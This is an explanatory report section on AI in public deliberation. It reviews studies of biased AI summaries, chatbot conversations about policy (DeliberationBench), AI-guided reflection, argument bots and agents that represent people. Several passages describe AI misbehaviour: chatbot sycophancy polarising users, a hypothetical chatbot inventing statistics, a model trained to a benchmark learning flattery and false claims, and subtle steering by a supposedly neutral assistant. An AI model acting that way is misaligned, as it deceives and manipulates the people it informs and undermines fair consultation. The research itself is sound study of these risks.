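An organizer could also ask for several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) describes research by Fish and colleagues on selecting a set of statements that represents opinions proportionally. A set of seven statements for the 100 commenters would probably include one for the 15 dissenters, who make up about a seventh of the group. A developer would then see the disagreement and have to resolve it openly.

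### Safeguards

Warning people about bias is the easiest safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, telling people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports better results from experiments in which people classified fictional tissue samples with a biased AI's help. Those participants could check the AI's answer by looking at the sample, whereas readers of a consultation summary would have to go back to the comments.

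Links to the original comments would let readers check a summary, but people may not use them. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a one-sided summary moved participants' opinions even though a balanced set of results appeared on the same page. The results were not clickable, so the experiment did not test links, but it suggests that an organizer should not rely on readers to correct a slanted summary just because the sources are nearby. Links are probably more useful to journalists and critics, who have a reason to look for omissions.

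Participants know best what they meant, which is a reason to ask them to approve the summary. The Habermas Machine does this by having participants rank and critique its statements, and the critiques led to statements that people liked better. But an overall approval rate can hide the same problem as an average score. A summary that ignores 15 dissenters still gets 85% approval if all 85 people in the majority approve it. Jakesch and colleagues also found that people are worse at noticing a slant they agree with. The organizer should therefore report approval separately for each side and look most closely at the minority's answers.

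Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. All 18 models in the DeliberationBank study represented unusual opinions less well, and by similar amounts, so three similar summaries could all omit the same people's opinions. Asking one language model to grade another's summary is also a weak check, because general-purpose models predicted human ratings poorly.

Human reviewers can miss things too, but they can catch a serious omission without reading every comment. Someone who reads 20 of the 100 comments, chosen at random, has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 15 dissenters. The reviewer should read these comments and write down the main positions and reasons before reading the summary, so that it does not influence what they notice.

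## AI as a discussion partner or representative

When a language model summarizes comments, people have already formed their opinions. Organizers can also use a model earlier, to talk with people while they make up their minds, to add arguments to a group's conversation, or to speak for people who aren't there. These roles make steering harder to detect. Critics can read the same for-and-against summary that everyone received, but a chatbot has a different conversation with each person.

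### Conversations about chatbot rules

DeliberationBench provides the most direct evidence on AI behavior norms. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals before and after talking to a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot, while the rest, the control group, discussed travel. Half of the topics, with 34 of the 65 proposals, came from Meta's 2023 forum, and two of these proposals mentioned romantic relationships with chatbots. The other topics came from deliberative polls on taxes, benefits, voting and climate.

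The researchers wanted to know how chatbots influence people when nobody has told them to persuade. In the policy conversations, they instructed the chatbots only not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could start with a ready-made message asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner. On average, they sent 6.6 messages in about ten minutes.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared how far average opinion moved after the conversations with how far it had moved in the deliberative poll. The two sets of changes were correlated for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01, so a correlation this strong would appear about once in a hundred times if there were no real relationship), and the other proposals gave a similar result. The researchers found no such relationship in the control group, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered more than just using a chatbot. But the control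 group was only a third as large, so a relationship there would have been harder to detect.

The effects of a poll and of chatbots on opinion can be correlated across proposals even if the two moved opinion in opposite directions on some of them. Suppose a poll changed average support for three proposals by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points, and chatbots changed it by +0.1, +0.3 and +0.5. The correlation would be perfect, although the poll lowered support for the first proposal and the chatbots raised it. A developer should therefore look at each proposal as well as the overall correlation.

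Individual answers on the chatbot proposals changed by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts rises and falls alike, so answers could change this much without average opinion moving. Some of the change would have happened without a conversation. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

Opinions also became more spread out, with the standard deviation of answers on the chatbot proposals growing by 0.10 points, whereas the Meta forum had reduced it by 0.13. This growth did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so it is weaker evidence than the correlation. Across all the polls, deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged.

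Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the difference. Someone who leans toward allowing romantic chatbots could come away more convinced that adults should choose for themselves, while someone who leans against them could come away more worried about dependence. In a group, each would probably have heard the other's view. The researchers did not test this, but a study could do so by instructing some chatbots to present the strongest case against the user's view and checking whether opinions still spread out.

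The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others. Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. An organizer therefore can't judge a chatbot's influence by asking people whether they enjoyed the conversation.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a conversation has more effect than reading the same arguments. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022) reports that good arguments made people much more positive about genetically modified organisms, but it found no evidence that an interactive chatbot persuaded them more than a plain list of the same arguments. That chatbot let people select prepared arguments, so a current model might be more persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues could have measured the difference by giving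 another group a for-and-against summary of each topic to read.

### Is a deliberative poll a fair standard?

Hewitt and colleagues favor deliberative polls as a standard because people can accept the procedure without agreeing on the result. If chatbots change opinion in a way similar to these polls, that is some reason to think they inform people rather than manipulate them.

But two processes can produce the same change for different reasons. A chatbot could turn people against secret use of their past conversations by explaining how companies store data, or by inventing a frightening statistic. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ and advise against using the benchmark as a training target. A model trained to reproduce the polls' results could learn to use whatever works, including flattery and false claims.

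Any faults in the polls also become faults in the standard. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this neutrally. They recommend particular concern when a chatbot departs from a poll in a way that benefits the company that made it. Agreement with the poll could be worrying too. If the briefing for Meta's forum and the chatbots both left out how companies profit from emotional attachment, both might make people more comfortable with that attachment, and the benchmark would count the agreement as a good sign.

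The age of the polls is a further problem, especially for questions about AI. The researchers left out topics such as immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They kept the chatbot proposals from 2023 because that poll was relatively recent, but chatbots had also changed a great deal since then. A person who reacted differently from the forum's participants might have done so just because they had more experience with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues expect many of their questions to need new polls soon.

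It is also unclear which part of a deliberative poll makes its influence legitimate. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that citizen jurors' opinions changed more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion. If deliberative polls work the same way, a chatbot that supplies good information could reproduce much of their effect on average opinion. But the case for these polls rests partly on participants having to answer people who disagree with them, which doesn't happen in a private conversation with a chatbot.

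For these reasons, the benchmark is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If chatbots and a poll move opinion on romance in opposite directions, a developer has good reason to read the conversations and find out why. If they move it in the same direction, the developer still needs to check whether the chatbots made true claims and presented both sides.

### Reflecting with an AI before a group discussion

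A chatbot that mostly asks questions should have less opportunity to influence people's views than one that supplies answers. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested such a chatbot on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short neutral text about one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), ending federal funding for public broadcasters, or police use of live facial recognition.

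For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to the chatbot, which helped them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others received the same prompts and wrote down their reflections alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two people from the same condition, without any AI.

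The discussions were better after reflection with the AI. Li and colleagues measured quality with an index based on features such as reasons for a position, respect for counterarguments and attempts to find common ground. Groups that reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that reflected in writing. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the AI made no difference. Written reflection brought no detectable improvement. The AI's benefit was concentrated in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy.

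Gemma 4, the language model that conducted the reflective conversations, also produced the quality scores, so it might have given higher scores to the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. Its scores agreed well with another model's scores and with human judgments of 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely to explain the whole result.

The table shows how opinions changed. The last two rows give the average size of individual changes, in either direction, on a scale from 1 to 7.

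| Change in opinion | Reflection with AI | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change by the end | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Since 17.4% of people changed their rating after just watching a video, the AI's effect is closer to 13 percentage points than to 30. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their views by about the same amount. The AI seems to have made some people reconsider earlier, while the others reconsidered once they talked to each other.

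Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. They also found no difference between conditions in the direction of the changes. But they caution that an early change of mind could reflect either careful thought or undesirable steering, and that even a chatbot designed to be neutral could subtly influence opinion. They tested only three policies, and an AI might favor one side on other subjects, including rules for AI companies.

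The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral, but besides asking questions, it was allowed to point out assumptions, introduce one competing consideration and summarize the user's view at the end. Each of these requires choosing what to emphasize. If someone supports romantic chatbots, for instance, the chatbot could raise dependence, privacy or company profits, and each might prompt different doubts.

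The timing of the final survey would therefore matter in a public consultation. In the experiment, two other people could challenge what the AI had suggested. A developer that asked people to vote right after reflecting with its chatbot would remove that check and record opinions when the AI's effect was largest.

Written reflection made people feel they understood the policy less well, and it left them with more extreme positions than the video did. Before the group discussion, people who had talked to the AI reported more empathy for their opponents than people who had reflected in writing. An organizer who worries about AI influence could have participants reflect in pairs instead, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

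### A bot that adds missing arguments

An AI can join a discussion instead of preparing people for it beforehand. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* describes two healthcare experiments in which a bot did this with groups of four or five people, all in Britain. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot randomly picked an argument from its prepared list that the group had not yet raised. It then asked, for example, "Have you considered reliability?" and added a sentence of explanation.

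In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups without the bot raised 15.4, and groups with it raised between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labeled it. These counts exclude the bot's own messages. Three interventions therefore led people to raise about one or two more arguments, either because they took up the bot's suggestion or because it prompted another idea. The bot worked best when the researchers labeled it a moderator.

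Participants noticed the new arguments but did not feel better represented. In the second experiment, groups with the bot rated their discussion 0.15 standard deviations less representative than control groups did, and thought that people had less opportunity to contribute. The bot had no effect on how evenly people took part. The researchers suggest that it sometimes interrupted with an argument unrelated to what people were discussing, and that its list of mainstream arguments may have made people with fringe views feel left out.

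The organizer controls the framing mostly through the list of arguments. The researchers built it from the answers of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. By a simple count, 17 of its 38 arguments describe benefits of AI in healthcare and 21 describe problems. Random selection does not guarantee balance, but limiting it to arguments the group has not yet made helps. If a group has talked mostly about job losses and privacy, a larger share of the remaining arguments will describe benefits, so the bot will tend to raise the side the group has neglected.

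The experiments don't show whether any of this changed opinions, although the researchers asked participants for their views on AI in healthcare beforehand. More arguments don't necessarily lead people to different conclusions. In the college discussions Goyal and colleagues studied, new ideas had no detectable effect on opinion. A developer could learn more by asking people about the same norm before and after discussions, some with the bot and some without.

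### Agents that speak for people

People without time to join a discussion could send an AI agent to represent them. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write open-ended policies on AI swarms (large numbers of AI agents working together), but the agents agreed almost immediately. The researchers then gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

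They measured how closely the final budget matched what each represented person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

Suppose a person wants to give the four priorities 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 25% each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. People with ordinary preferences would score well whatever their agents did. To address this, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, models and speaking order across 5,947 simulated discussions.

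Five of the six features the study varied affected the result. An invented person got a budget closer to their wishes when their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, stated exact numbers or spoke later. Stating the numbers honestly worked better than exaggerating them. Of the five models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least. It made no difference whether an agent relied on logical arguments or on personal stories and emotion.

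Some of these effects would be unfair in a real consultation. A person should not have more say over chatbot rules because they pay for a better model or because their agent speaks last. In the study, another AI revised the budget after each agent spoke, so the last agent spoke just before the final draft. An organizer could limit message length, give everyone the same model and have the AI write the budget only after all the agents had finished. Assertiveness is harder to regulate, because some people care more about an issue than others. If everyone learned that uncooperative agents do better, the discussion could also become a contest between stubborn agents.

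The simulations cannot show how people feel about being represented, so Anthis and colleagues asked 746 Americans to try three processes, each on a different AI safety topic. In one, they discussed the topic with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. Their average satisfaction ratings were 7.6 out of 10 for the discussion, 6.9 for the agent that spoke for them and 6.1 for the AI that wrote the budget.

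Anthis and colleagues report that having an agent represent people closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the fairness gap. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire completed after each process. When people compared all three processes and rated them out of 10, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Agents fell between the other two processes on both measures, but the loss from not speaking for oneself looks larger in the ratings.

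"Direct" participation here meant talking to AI agents, so the ratings don't show how representation compares with a discussion among people. When the researchers asked participants to imagine that comparison, they were evenly split. Most felt their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

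Participants also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 after an agent represented them. No control group completed the budget twice without a process in between, so part of this change may be ordinary inconsistency. The difference is still relevant to organizers who use agents, because an agent argues for the views a person held at the interview, and that person might have changed them after hearing the discussion. Organizers could allow for this by showing people the arguments and asking them to confirm or revise their instructions before the final draft.

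### Who stays away

These experiments all studied people who had already agreed to take part. In a real consultation, some people may decline when they learn that AI is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested this with 1,850 German adults in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025). Each person read about six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarizing contributions or flagging disruptive behavior. The researchers randomly described three as the work of AI and three as the work of human moderators.

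47.4% of answers expressed willingness to take part when humans did the task, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. People also expected AI-run discussions to be of lower quality. They were wary of using AI to summarize contributions, organize arguments and combine opinions, all of which consultation organizers hope to automate. The researchers asked the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run discussion for their reasons. Of these, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

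The respondents never used an AI system, and saying no in a survey is easier than turning down a real invitation. Some might have changed their minds after trying one. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments slightly preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and labeling the healthcare bot as AI did not reduce its effect. But these participants had already agreed to join, so we can't tell from their reactions how many others would have declined.

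AI involvement lowered willingness by an average of 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The drop grew by 0.13 points for each additional point of concern about AI's risks, so someone one point more concerned than average, but otherwise typical, would lose 0.43 points, and someone one point less concerned would lose 0.17. The drop was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI.

This can change the result of a consultation even if the AI is perfectly neutral. Suppose an organizer invites 1,000 people, half of them worried about AI and half relaxed about it. Of the worried half, 70% oppose romantic chatbots, compared with 30% of the relaxed half. If 47% of each half accept, the participants are evenly split on romance. Now suppose that the organizer announces an AI moderator, and that acceptance falls to 33% among the worried and stays at 47% among the relaxed. The share of participants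 who oppose romantic chatbots becomes

(165 × 0.70 + 235 × 0.30) ÷ 400 = 46.5%.

The loss of participants has lowered measured opposition by 3.5 percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind. The same loss might hardly matter on a subject such as farm subsidies, where people's views have little to do with how much they worry about AI. But on AI behavior norms, the people who stay away are especially likely to want stricter rules.

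If people who distrust AI decline to join discussions run by one, weighting the results by age, gender and education would probably not correct for their absence, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that willingness to take part divides by attitudes toward AI instead of the usual social differences. Hiding the AI would keep more people in but deceive them about who was running the discussion. It would be better to ask about attitudes toward AI in the recruitment survey, before describing the format, and compare those who accept with those who decline. The organizer could also offer some groups a human moderator, so that people who distrust AI can still help decide how it should behave.
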